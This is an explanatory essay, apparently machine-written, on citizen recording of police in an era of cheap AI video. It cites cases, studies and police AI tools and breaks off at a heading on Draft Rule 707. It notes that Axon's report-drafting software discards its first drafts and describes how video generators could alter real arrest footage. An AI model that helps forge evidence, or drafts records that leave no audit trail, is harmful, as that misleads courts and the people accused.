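# Citizen Recording as a Check on AI-Enabled Policing When Video Is Easy to Fake

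## How filming the police works as a check, and what AI changes

Citizen documentation is the recording, keeping and sharing of police conduct by members of the public. Most of it is bystander video, meaning footage from someone who is neither an officer nor a fixed surveillance camera, now usually shot on a phone. After an arrest or a shooting, the officers write the official account, and the person they arrested or shot may be in a cell or dead. Footage from a third party acts as a check by giving reporters, lawyers and courts something to compare with that account.

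The killing of Renee Good shows how citizens' recordings can check an official account. On 7 January 2026 Jonathan Ross, a federal immigration agent, shot Good at a protest on a Minneapolis street. Federal officials said that Good had run Ross over and that he had fired in self-defence. Several bystanders and Good's wife had filmed. News outlets examined the clips frame by frame, and the New York Times found no indication that Good had run the agent over, according to the University of Colorado Boulder article *What Video Evidence Can Reveal — and Conceal*. Immigration agents are not city police, but the case for filming them is the same because they also carry guns and make arrests.

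Official footage is video that the police make and hold, chiefly from body-worn and dashboard cameras. It includes Ross's own recording of the encounter, which he made as an agent on duty and which preserved Good's last recorded words, "I'm not mad at you." Official footage can therefore hurt the officer who filmed it, but the agency decides when anyone else sees it. Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, noted that government agencies restricted access to evidence both in Good's case and after federal officers killed Alex Pretti in the same city. The camera's position also matters. Research that CU Boulder describes found that people who watch body-camera footage of an incident are less likely to judge that the officer acted intentionally than people who watch dashboard footage of the same incident.

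AI-enabled policing is police work that uses AI, such as face recognition, number-plate tracking or machine-drafted reports. In face recognition, software searches a database of identity photographs for faces similar to one in footage, and the police may arrest the person whose photograph comes up. Sandra Ristovska, a media scholar who founded the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, counts at least 15 documented cases in which a mismatch led to a wrongful arrest. The people arrested spent between one night and 17 months in jail.

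### Five conditions

The argument that public recording restrains the police is really a chain of five claims.

1. Someone can film the conduct and keep the file.
2. The conduct that matters is visible.
3. Someone can show that the file is genuine.
4. The public or a court accepts it.
5. An institution acts on it.

All five conditions have to hold for filming to work as a check, so making one or two of them modestly less likely does a lot of harm. If, for illustration, each condition holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones do, all five hold 0.8⁵ of the time, or about 33%. If conditions 3 and 4 instead hold 60% of the time, the figure falls to 0.8³ × 0.6², or about 18%. Officers who expect to be filmed may also behave better, but only if they expect someone to believe the recording and act on it.

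Preserving a video is harder than recording one. Users and platforms delete posts, and platforms also compress videos and strip out their metadata, which shows when and on what device they were made. Amanda Anderson, a video journalist at the Minnesota Star Tribune, told fellow journalists that it was important to save copies of the Minneapolis clips immediately in case the posts disappeared.

Citizen video can only check what the cameras capture, even when many are running. Star Tribune journalists debated whether they could report that Ross had left the scene. They could follow the agent from clip to clip by his haircut, but they lost sight of him for a few frames between two clips and held the claim back. The gap can be much larger with AI-enabled policing, because a bystander might film an entire wrongful arrest and capture nothing of the database search that caused it.

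Conditions 3 and 4 sound alike, but one can hold without the other, because people may doubt a genuine clip or believe a forged one. The public also makes up its mind within hours, while a court rules months later under rules of evidence, though Ristovska says American courts lack clear guidelines for video.

Then somebody with power has to respond. In 1991 a bystander with a camcorder recorded four Los Angeles officers beating Rodney King. Millions of people saw the 81-second clip on television and it was central to the trial, but the officers were still acquitted at first. The results in 2026 were better in one respect. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, looked at more than 300 arrests of protesters and bystanders during that year's immigration sweeps. It found that more than a third of the cases were dismissed when video debunked the arresting officers' statements, according to CU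 Boulder. Dismissal frees the accused but does not by itself penalize the officer.

### What video generators can do at the end of 2026

Generative AI bears most directly on conditions 3 and 4 because people can use it to make deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered with AI and presented as genuine recordings. Public tools now turn a typed description into a short, realistic clip with sound for a dollar or two. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released on 5 November 2026, makes clips of three to fifteen seconds with lip-synced speech, which users can revise by typing requests in plain language (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). After a 30% price cut (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026), it costs $0.07 a second at 720p (ADSLZone, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos*, 2026), so a 15-second clip costs $1.05. Google also offers 15-second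 clips at no extra charge in its video editor, Vids. MAGI-2, which the Chinese start-up Sand.ai released on 25 November, makes 30 seconds of 1080p video with dialogue and background noise for $2.40 (自由時報, *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一*, 2026). Its strongest rival, Seedance 2.5, costs about seven times as much per second. At the low end of the market, Vidu Q4 starts at 0.09 yuan a second, roughly one US cent (钛媒体, *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*).

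MAGI-2's ability to edit existing video matters more for arrest footage than its price. A user can change the people, the actions or part of the picture while keeping most of the original framing and camera movement. A forger can therefore start from a real recording of a street and alter only what an officer's hands do.

Making a fake police video takes almost no skill. Soon after OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, a journalist typed a request for body-camera footage of officers arresting a dark-skinned man in a department store. In less than a minute, Sora 2 produced a video that CU Boulder described as eerily believable. OpenAI has since withdrawn Sora 2, but many similar services remain.

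Company rules put some obstacles in the way of faking video. When Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built *DF26*, a test set of synthetic videos of people speaking in public, they left commercial generators out of the "official statement" category to avoid breaching the platform's terms. Google embeds a hidden watermark in every Omni video, according to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*. Such rules don't bind open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, and these models are no longer far behind in quality. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), summarising another site's ranking, puts at least one of them in the top three. Shykula and colleagues found that three open models took between 3 and 33 minutes to make a five-second clip on a single data-centre chip. Length is still a weak constraint, since the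 King video ran for 81 seconds and no generator described here makes more than 30 in one go, but Google advertises Omni's ability to extend a clip into a longer sequence.

### Fakes believed, genuine footage disbelieved

One threat is that people mistake fakes for real footage. Shykula and colleagues showed viewers silent five-second clips, and the viewers recognised 52.6% of the synthetic ones and 76.0% of the real ones. At those rates, if real and fake clips are equally common, a clip that a viewer calls real has only a 62% chance of being real. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 untrained people on 36 clips and got 60% correct overall. The participants recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image but only 43% of those it had made from text alone, which is worse than guessing.

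None of these clips showed an arrest. The first study used people addressing a camera, an interviewer or an audience, and the second used historical, film and nature scenes, so the exact figures will not apply to a shaky phone video of a struggle. It is clearer that AI-generated material is getting harder to spot. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reported that US adults spotted still images from early Midjourney models 71% of the time, but those from models since 2025 only 54% of the time. An expert told CBS News for *Can you spot an AI image?* that familiar giveaways, such as distorted fingers, have largely gone. Overconfidence may make things worse. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) links overconfidence in spotting AI video to the intention to share it, although people who state that intention in a survey may not act on it.

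People who believe a fake video may blame an officer for a beating that never took place, or a suspect for a crime shown in what looks like body-camera footage. Ristovska worries especially that such fakes will incriminate members of racial and ethnic minorities. When someone exposes a fake, people also have reason to distrust the genuine clips that circulated beside it.

The other threat is that an officer, an agency or a defence lawyer can claim that a genuine recording is AI-made. Researchers call the benefit a wrongdoer gets this way the liar's dividend. Some viewers are ready to believe such a claim. In the two studies of video, viewers with no stake in the answer wrongly called 24% and 36% of the real clips fake. Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of the content people widely view online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in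 a world where even reality is suspect*. Someone who believes that figure will find a denial plausible. Ristovska fears that jurors will come to give little or no weight to authentic footage.

People also doubt images released by officials. Jake Steinberg, a graphics reporter at the Star Tribune, pointed out that the US Department of Homeland Security had used AI to alter a photograph of an arrest in Minneapolis so that the woman appeared to be crying. When the government later released a picture of the gun it said agents had recovered from Pretti, people immediately asked whether the picture was real. A passer-by with a phone usually has none of the staff, records and equipment that an agency can use to answer such a question.

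Viewers need a way to tell real recordings from forgeries, because general advice to be more sceptical cannot fix both problems. A viewer who calls every clip fake will never fall for a forgery but will also reject every real recording of police violence.

### Detection, provenance and authentication

People often use these three words interchangeably. In a hypothetical case, a woman on the pavement films two officers kneeling on a handcuffed man and posts the forty-second clip that evening. A reporter downloads a copy, and a year later the man's lawyer wants a jury to see it.

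Detection means using a file's content to judge whether AI made or altered it. The reporter could look for impossible shadows, or run the copy through software that returns a score. The software can fail badly on generators it wasn't trained on. In Shykula and colleagues' tests, one detector scored 94.3 on an older set of face-swapped videos, on a scale where 50 is chance, and 49.8 on the researchers' own set. Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI made or altered the file, so if the woman had posted a real video of a different arrest in a different city, it would correctly find nothing synthetic.

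A file's provenance is the record of where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. To establish it, the reporter traces the first upload, finds the woman and asks for the original from her phone, with its metadata intact. This would expose the video from the wrong city. Some cameras and editing programs can also attach a signed history to a file, which automates part of this tracing. A missing history proves little, because platforms routinely strip metadata from genuine clips. Even complete provenance doesn't show what the officers and the man did before she pressed record.

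Authentication is the legal step in which the lawyer has to show the court that the clip is what the lawyer says it is, a recording of this man's arrest. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets this requirement in US federal courts. The lawyer may not need software, because the woman can testify that she filmed the clip and that it shows what she saw. If the judge admits the clip, the jurors may watch it and are still free to disbelieve it. But the woman may be too afraid of the police to testify, or may have posted the clip under a name that nobody can trace. The lawyer then has to authenticate it with the file's history, other recordings of the same street, or an expert's opinion of the pixels.

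## What bystander video has shown and what followed

In the four best-known American cases of bystander video, nobody seriously argued that the footage was fake. The cases therefore provide little evidence about authenticity, but they are a good test of the first and last of the five conditions, that someone can film the police and that an institution acts on the recording.

| Case | First official account | What the bystander's video showed | What followed |
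|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney King, Los Angeles, 1991 | The sergeant in charge reported minor facial cuts from contact with the asphalt | Officers striking King dozens of times with batons as he lay or crawled on the ground | A state jury acquitted the officers in 1992; a federal jury convicted two of the four in 1993 |
| Eric Garner, New York, 2014 | An internal police report left out any contact with Garner's neck | An officer with an arm round Garner's neck, and Garner repeating "I can't breathe" | A grand jury declined to indict; the city paid $5.9 million and fired the officer in 2019 |
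| Walter Scott, North Charleston, 2015 | Officer Michael Slager said that Scott had taken his Taser and that he feared for his life | Slager firing eight shots at Scott as he ran away | A state jury deadlocked; Slager pleaded guilty to a federal charge and got 20 years |
| George Floyd, Minneapolis, 2020 | Police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident" | Officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on Floyd's neck for about nine minutes | A state jury convicted Chauvin of murder; the other three officers also went to prison |

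In the King, Scott and Floyd cases, prosecutors charged officers within two weeks, and might never have done so without the footage. The Christopher Commission, which investigated the Los Angeles police after the King beating, doubted that the department would have opened an inquiry without the video. King's brother had tried and failed to file a complaint, and the officers had falsified their report.

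Convictions were harder to get. Lawyers for the officers who beat King played the tape to the jury frame by frame, and a police expert described each blow as a response to a movement King made. The linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin analysed this testimony in *Professional Vision* (1994) and found that it shifted attention from the batons to small movements of King's body.

Some legal questions about police force also can't be answered directly from a recording. Since Graham v. Connor (1989), courts have judged police force by what a reasonable officer at the scene would have done, without the benefit of hindsight. A federal civil-rights conviction requires proof that the officer broke the law wilfully. Federal prosecutors decided in 2019 that they could not prove this against Daniel Pantaleo, the officer who held Garner, even though the medical examiner had ruled the death a homicide.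 The state grand jury met in secret, so the public does not know why it declined to indict him.

In the Scott case, a passer-by, Feidin Santana, started filming after the struggle had begun, so his video did not show what came before. Slager testified that Scott had come at him with the Taser, and the jurors could not agree on a verdict.

The Floyd prosecution had the most evidence. Darnella Frazier, who was 17, posted her recording that night, and the department fired all four officers the next day. Her video started the case, but jurors also saw footage from the officers' body cameras and heard the city's police chief testify that Chauvin had broken department policy.

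Cases become famous partly because of what follows them, so these four are weak evidence of how often filming has consequences. Breah Bedford's case is probably more typical. A 2018 video of her shaking on the ground after a Chicago officer shoved her went viral. The city's police oversight agency cleared the officer in 2020, and Bedford then sued. Testimony at her trial suggested that she might have faked the seizure-like episodes in the video. In October 2026 a federal appeals court refused her a new trial, as Hecke (2026) reported in *8 years after Pride Parade video went viral, court rejects woman's bid*.

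### Immigration agents, 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025, the US government has carried out large immigration sweeps in several cities, and recordings of the agents have led to new cases. In most of them, the recording helped the person under arrest.

The clearest example is Gabriel Hurtado-Cariaco, a Venezuelan delivery driver whom two federal agents stopped near his home in Bellevue, Nebraska, in June 2025. A complaint written the next day alleged that he threw himself at a female agent, causing her head to hit the ground, and then choked her. The attorney general announced an attempted murder charge. But a 20-year-old in his car and his father at a window had filmed the struggle, for 47 seconds and 1 minute 48 seconds respectively. Sanchez's CNN report, *A Venezuelan man was accused of trying to murder an ICE officer*, quotes the judge as saying that the only chokeholds in the videos were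 by the agents. There was no body-camera footage. His public defender said, "If no one had recorded it, we'd be going to trial."

The videos helped Hurtado-Cariaco slowly and only in part. The younger man began filming about five seconds into the struggle and missed the start. Federal agents came across the videos on social media in mid-July, weeks after the arrest. The US Attorney's Office in Nebraska says it downgraded the charge to assault after reviewing them, but in November prosecutors replaced the attempted-murder count with one of material support for a terrorist organisation, which carries up to 20 years. Hurtado-Cariaco eventually pleaded guilty to forcibly resisting arrest and injuring an officer, and in July 2026 the judge sentenced him to 14 months. The judge had no doubt that he was guilty of resisting, but called the official reports embellished and said "it shouldn't have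 taken the videos to come out to get there." Asked about the case afterwards, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) repeated its original account.

Dana Briggs, a 70-year-old Air Force veteran, was protesting outside an immigration detention facility in Broadview, near Chicago, on 27 September 2025. A fellow protester's viral video showed a masked agent knocking him to the ground. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois (2025), in *Five Individuals Charged in Federal Court in Chicago*, accused Briggs of felony assault for allegedly making contact with an agent's arm as the agent tried to extend a safety perimeter. Prosecutors reduced the charge to a misdemeanour in October.

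Prosecutors asked for the charge to be dismissed, though Poynter describes the case as ending when a judge dismissed it after reviewing body-camera footage that the government had kept from the public. Their one-sentence *Government's Motion to Dismiss* gave no reason. The night before, the defence had listed Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol chief who led the Chicago operation, as a witness. Prosecutors may have dropped the charge because of the video or because Bovino might testify. The magistrate judge, Gabriel Fuentes, relied partly on the restricted video in granting the motion, as Fuentes (2025) explained in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. He also lifted the restriction on the relevant part of the video and barred prosecutors from bringing the charge again.

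Briggs was one of five people whom agents arrested at Broadview that night. In each case, the agent who swore to the charges also swore that they had watched video of the encounter and that it supported their account. Fuentes signed the original complaints on the strength of those assurances, but all five cases collapsed. A grand jury refused to indict two of the defendants. Prosecutors dropped a third case after watching more body-camera footage, and a fourth for reasons related to the defendant's medical or mental condition.

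The response was much faster in Woodland, California. On 20 October 2026 an SUV driven by an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hit Antonio Moreida, a volunteer who had gone to document an operation. DHS said the next morning that an "agitator" had jumped onto the hood and slid off. By then recordings from a surveillance camera, a bystander's phone and Moreida's own GoPro were already public, according to Cuevas and Alvarado (2026), in *ICE said a man jumped on the hood of their vehicle*. Later that day the city's police said that video showed the vehicle striking Moreida and that he had not jumped. The official account changed on 22 October, when ICE said that he was standing in the road and officers had tried to drive round him while braking. The Dispute Index's *Antonio Moreida* (2026) notes that police also found that the driver braked before the collision and reported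 the collision. Police planned to send their criminal investigation to the county prosecutor.

ProPublica reporters, working with the documentary programme FRONTLINE, found that video repeatedly contradicted arresting officers during the sweeps, but they did not count how many cases depended on it. CU Boulder's summary overstates their finding by saying that video debunked the officers in more than a third of the arrests ProPublica counted. That third also includes arrests for which prosecutors never filed charges and cases that they lost at trial.

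These prosecutions have still failed at an unusually high rate. In the Chicago area, prosecutors dropped charges in at least 75 of 109 cases. In California, 116 arrests had led to 32 convictions, with 38 cases pending, so fewer than half of the finished cases ended in conviction. Across the federal courts, judges and prosecutors dismissed only 8.2% of criminal cases in 2022. One of the Chicago defendants, Cole Sheridan, spent three and a half days in jail, accused of attacking Bovino. Prosecutors moved to drop the case about a month after his arrest, when a bystander's video surfaced that clearly showed no assault.

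These numbers can't show how much difference filming made. The reporters found cases through social media, news stories and court records, so their sample probably includes too many filmed arrests, and they had no comparison group of unfilmed ones. Andrew Boutros, the US attorney in Chicago, says his office dropped some cases even though a crime had been committed. Agents who were new to crowd control may also have made weak arrests whose cases would have collapsed whether or not anyone filmed them.

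Officers seldom face charges. In one exception, from the Minneapolis crackdown of January 2026, prosecutors found that a city camera's footage did not support an ICE officer's account of shooting a man. They charged the officer with assault and falsely reporting a crime, and he has pleaded not guilty to lying to investigators, according to AP's *ICE officer pleads not guilty to lying about shooting* (2026).

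### When official footage comes out late

A bystander can publish a clip within minutes, but an agency can hold its own footage for months. The public first saw the city camera's video of that Minneapolis shooting in April, nearly three months later. In *New video contradicts ICE's original story about North Minneapolis shooting* (2026), Axios asked why federal officials had taken weeks to back away from their story and drop the charges against the wounded man.

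The killing of Laquan McDonald shows how publicity can affect what officials do with evidence they already have. In October 2014 a Chicago officer, Jason Van Dyke, shot the 17-year-old 16 times. The city withheld the dashboard-camera video for 13 months, until a judge ordered its release in a journalist's lawsuit. Prosecutors had access to the video for most of that time but charged Van Dyke with murder only on the day the city released it. A jury convicted him of second-degree murder in 2018.

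Agencies can also release the footage favorable to them first. After Chicago police killed Harith Augustus in 2018, the authorities published body-camera video within 24 hours to support the officers' account but held back important dashboard footage for 13 months, according to Poynter. By the time people could see the killing from that other angle, the news media had turned to other stories.

### Why the angle matters

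The order of release in the Augustus case matters more because viewers infer less intent from body-camera footage than from dashboard footage. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) found this in eight experiments with 2,119 participants, using both staged scenes and real police videos (*Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent*).

The researchers traced part of the effect to how little of the wearer appears on screen. In one test, they filmed body-camera scenes in which the wearer's arms and legs regularly came into view, and Courthouse News reported that the gap between the two kinds of footage disappeared. Across all 26 videos in the experiments, the share of time the person was on screen predicted how viewers judged intent, while the number of appearances and the length of each did not. *Look there!*, by Jones, Crozier and Strange, found the same tendency to see body-camera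 wearers as acting less intentionally.

In laboratory experiments that Poynter describes, viewers of body-camera footage were more likely to blame dark-skinned people than light-skinned people for what happened to them, and this bias was stronger than with other types of footage. People also tend to judge someone more harshly when they watch that person's actions in slow motion. In the King trial, where the defence had directed the jurors' attention to King, slow motion may have made his movements look more deliberate.

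Turner and colleagues did not test phone footage, but the same mechanism should apply because a bystander on the pavement, like a dashboard camera, normally has the officer in full view. If so, bystander video would be useful even when every officer at the scene has a working body camera. Jurors who deliberate for days over several recordings may be less swayed by the angle than participants who watch one short clip.

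### Do cameras change complaints, charges or trust?

Researchers can't assign bystanders to police encounters at random, so the best experiments on cameras test body-worn ones, and their results conflict. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) randomised 988 shifts in Rialto, a small Californian city, so that officers wore cameras on about half of them. Complaints against the department fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) ran a far larger trial with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and found no significant effect on complaints, use of force or court outcomes.

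The Washington trial deserves more weight because it was larger and complaints in Rialto were few to begin with. It may have found no effect because Washington's officers already expected passers-by to film them. If so, the trial measured only the effect of adding a second camera, and bystanders' phones may have changed behaviour before it started. The trial can't settle this, since every officer in it worked among people with phones.

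Trust in the police fell after the Floyd video. In Gallup's annual poll, the share of American adults with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police dropped from 53% in 2019 to 48% in 2020, then recovered to 51% in 2021. People interviewed in 2020 had also lived through weeks of protests and news coverage, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the recording. Even if the video caused the whole drop, five points that mostly reversed within a year would be a modest effect for one of the most widely seen videos of police violence ever made.

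### The right to film

Bystander video depends on people being free to record the police. In 2007 Boston police arrested Simon Glik for filming an arrest with his phone. Four years later the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, ruled in Glik v. Cunniffe that the First Amendment protects people who film officers doing their job in public. By 2023 eight of the twelve regional appeals courts had recognised some version of this right, and the Fourth Circuit had extended protection to livestreaming a traffic stop. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, had not squarely recognised the right. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

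Even where the right to film exists, it can be hard to enforce. Under qualified immunity, a person can't win damages from an officer unless the right was already clearly established when the officer violated it. In 2017 the Third Circuit, in Fields v. City of Philadelphia, and the Fifth Circuit, in Turner v. Driver, recognised a right to film but still protected the officers from damages on that claim.

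Several states have tried to make people film from farther away. Arizona banned recording within 8 feet of police activity in 2022, but a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. Indiana (2023) and Louisiana (2024) made it a crime to come within 25 feet of an officer after being ordered to stay back. Federal courts blocked both laws, in Indiana's case because an officer could order someone back for any reason or none. Florida's 25-foot law, in force since January 2025, is narrower because it applies only to people who intend to interfere with, threaten or harass the officer.

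Distance reduces what a recording can prove. At 25 feet, a 1080p frame from a phone with a 70-degree field of view covers a width of about 10.7 metres, so an officer's hand 10 centimetres wide would span about 18 pixels. At 8 feet it would span about 56. Zooming in or filming in 4K recovers some detail, but a frightened person with a cheap phone may do neither. Frazier stood much closer than 25 feet when she filmed Floyd.

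The most heated recent disputes are over filming immigration agents. In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said that videotaping agents on operations was a form of violence against them. That same month Julian Pecora Cardenas followed a convoy of Border Patrol vans near Los Angeles for half an hour, livestreaming on Instagram. Agents pulled him from his car and slammed him to the pavement, and he suffered a concussion. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to impede the agents, alleging he had tried to block their vehicles. ProPublica reported that they dropped the charge within days of seeing his video, which contradicted the allegation.

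Filming an agent can still be part of a crime. In February 2026 a jury convicted two activists of stalking after they livestreamed themselves following an immigration agent home, though it acquitted them of conspiracy. Cases that fall between following an agent home and filming from the pavement are harder to decide, and courts have disagreed about how far to protect observers in the meantime. In January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota ordered agents not to retaliate against people peacefully observing them, but the Eighth Circuit suspended the order before the end of the month.

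Winning in court may not be enough to keep people filming. Ramsey Orta, who recorded Garner's death, later went to prison on drug and weapons charges and said the police had targeted him because of the video. Pecora Cardenas, who said "I don't want to be assaulted again," has not tried to observe federal agents since his arrest.

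## What a camera can and cannot show of police use of AI

Even a bystander with a legal right to film, a good phone and a clear view can miss the important step when police use AI, because it often happens on a server or on a screen that faces the officer. The records needed to understand that step belong to the police or their suppliers.

### Face recognition

Face-recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the one for each photograph in a database. It gives each comparison a similarity score, then returns either the photographs that score above a threshold or a ranked list of candidates. A detective can run a still from a shop's security camera through such a system months after a theft, out of sight of anyone on the street.

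Immigration agents in the United States now run facial recognition searches in front of the person they have stopped, so bystanders can film them. Agents from ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. It relies on a CBP system that normally photographs travellers entering and leaving the country, according to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. The public learned of the app only through leaked emails and documents, as Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out.

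404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street* describes a video, reportedly from Chicago, in which Border Patrol agents stop two young men on bikes. The one filming says he was born in the US but has no ID on him. An agent calls to a colleague, "can you do facial?" The colleague turns the young man towards the sun, holds a phone over his face for a couple of seconds, looks at the screen and asks him to verify his name. The video ends there. It shows that agents scanned someone who had told them he was a citizen, but not whether the app found the right person or how close the match was.

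The app's user manuals describe some of what the agent sees. After a match, the screen can display the person's name, nationality, date of birth and identification numbers, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their removal, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The score matters because the database is so large. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search of 200 million images would produce about 200 false matches. In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony that the app had given two different wrong names for a woman agents had detained in Oregon. Her case became known because an official described it in court.

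Cameras occasionally capture the screen. CNN reviewed dozens of videos of immigration agents using face recognition, and one from Minnesota shows the app open on an agent's phone, according to GoTranscript's *ICE Uses Phone Facial Recognition During Field Stops*. The result is much harder to read. In a 1080p video shot from 3 metres away with a 70-degree field of view, letters 3 millimetres tall would be less than two pixels high.

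Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials treat an apparent match in the agency's facial recognition app as "definitive" and that an officer may ignore even a birth certificate. In a version of the app for local police, the officer may not see the match. After a scan, the app tells the officer to contact ICE or let the person go, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Even a sharp recording of that screen would show only the instruction.

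### Number-plate readers

A number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, and its software records each plate as text with the time and place. The system can alert police when a plate is on a watch list, for example of stolen cars, and officers can search past sightings to find out where a car has been. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, also lets police search by a vehicle's make and colour, and its customers can give other forces across the country access to their cameras.

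An alert can lead to a stop that people film. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls out of her car at gunpoint. A bystander's video showed the children face down in a car park, some of them in handcuffs. The video could not show that a plate reader had matched the car to a stolen motorcycle with the same number, registered in Montana. The police disclosed this error themselves. Otherwise, viewers would have seen the force without knowing about the error that led to it. The city later paid $1.9 million to settle the family's lawsuit.

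A bystander can't film a police search of stored license plate images, but anyone can photograph the cameras that take them. Volunteers for DeFlock, a project that the software engineer Will Freeman started in 2024, have mapped tens of thousands of these plate readers and the direction many of them face. Drivers can use the map to see how much of a town the cameras cover, and residents can use it to ask their council about a camera it has never discussed. The map can't show who searched the images or why.

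Search logs can show police use of AI that a bystander's camera cannot. Flock's license-plate reader system records who ran each search, when, and the reason the officer typed. State public-records laws let anyone request an agency's documents, although agencies can withhold some, often by citing an open investigation. In May 2025, 404 Media published an analysis of logs that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois. It found more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. The Illinois secretary of state later audited Flock and found that it had given U.S. Customs and Border Protection access to the state's plate data, which Illinois law restricts. Reporters also found that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and had given her abortion as the reason.

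One town's log of plate-camera searches can expose searches by officers a thousand miles away, because a nationwide search leaves an entry with every agency whose cameras it covers. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, analysed 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found that more than 50 had run searches connected with protests. People filming plate cameras could not have revealed this. But an officer can enter a reason as vague as "investigation", and the log doesn't show whether a stated reason is true.

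### Drones

Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and many other forces have copied them. A drone takes off from a rooftop and reaches the address before a patrol car, while an officer watches the video from a control room. On newer models, software handles most of the flying and can keep the camera on a moving person or car.

A bystander can film a drone overhead, but the recording proves little beyond its presence. A drone 60 centimetres wide, filmed from 60 metres away with the same phone settings as before, spans about 14 pixels. A viewer can't tell where its camera is pointing, whether it has zoomed in on a garden or whether software is following someone. Most drones in the United States must broadcast an identification number and position that some phone apps can receive, though regulators can exempt the police.

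Drone flight records are more useful. Chula Vista publishes its flights, and WIRED analysed nearly 10,000 of them in 2024. About one in ten had no stated purpose, and the reporters could not connect them to an emergency call. The video is harder to get. Arturo Castañares, a local newspaper publisher, sued for a month of drone footage, and in 2023 a state appeals court ruled that the city could not treat all of it as exempt investigative records. The city could still withhold footage that was part of an investigation, so the recordings people most want may stay secret.

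### Machine-drafted reports

Axon, which makes many of the body cameras used by American police, launched Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes body camera audio and uses a large language model to turn the transcript into a draft police report. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and signs it. The first version worked from audio alone, so the draft depended more on what the officer said aloud than on what happened. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the transcript includes the shout but doesn't show that the man was still.

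Bystander video is a good check on this kind of error because it shows what the software left out. Some errors are obvious without video. Poynter described a case in which the microphone picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and the tool reported that a Utah officer had turned into a frog. Nobody will believe that, but a reader has no reason to question a plausible error, such as a false statement that a suspect's hand was near his waistband.

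If video shows that a police report is false, the officer may have lied, or may have signed an AI draft without noticing the software's mistake. The first draft would usually settle which happened, but EFF found in 2025 that Draft One, Axon's report-writing software, did not keep it. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for customers. An officer caught in a false statement could therefore blame the software, and nobody could check. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final version.

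Cameras occasionally record officers using AI to draft reports. In a November 2025 opinion on the use of force against protesters in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis noted that body-camera footage showed an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a short sentence and several images. She wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility. A bystander would have had little chance of filming the agent doing this.

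### A false match and an arrest on the lawn

Robert Williams's case shows which records people would need besides video of an arrest to check how police used AI. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned 243 photographs ranked by similarity. Williams's old driving-licence photograph was ninth. An examiner picked it as the best match and sent it to Detroit as a lead. A detective then put Williams's picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person. She chose Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

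Suppose that a neighbour had filmed the whole arrest from across the road.

| What Williams has to prove | Would the neighbour's video prove it? | What else would |
|---|---|---|
| Officers arrested him in front of his family | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| The case began with a face-recognition search | Only if an officer mentioned it | The search request and the examiner's report |
| The match was weak | No | The still, the settings used, and the candidate list with ranks and scores |
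| Police did little to check it | No | The line-up record, the detective's notes and the warrant application |
| He did not steal the watches | No | Evidence of where he was at the time |

The neighbour's video would mainly help show how the officers treated Williams. He learned about the search because a detective suggested during questioning that the computer had got it wrong. His ninth-place ranking on the list came out after he sued. He also had his own recording, a clip he had posted on Instagram around the time of the theft, which showed him in his car on the way home from work. In 2024 Detroit settled for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face match.

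Judges who sign warrants may not know that police used face recognition either. To get a warrant for Randal Reid's arrest, Louisiana police told a judge that a "credible source" had identified him, but the source was face-recognition software. Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail in 2022. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records it could examine had arrested people after face matches without independent evidence against them.

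Defendants can ask a court to order disclosure. In State v. Arteaga (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the facial recognition search that had led police to him, including the software's error rates and the other candidates it returned. Such requests help only defendants who know that police ran a search.

### Draft Rule 707

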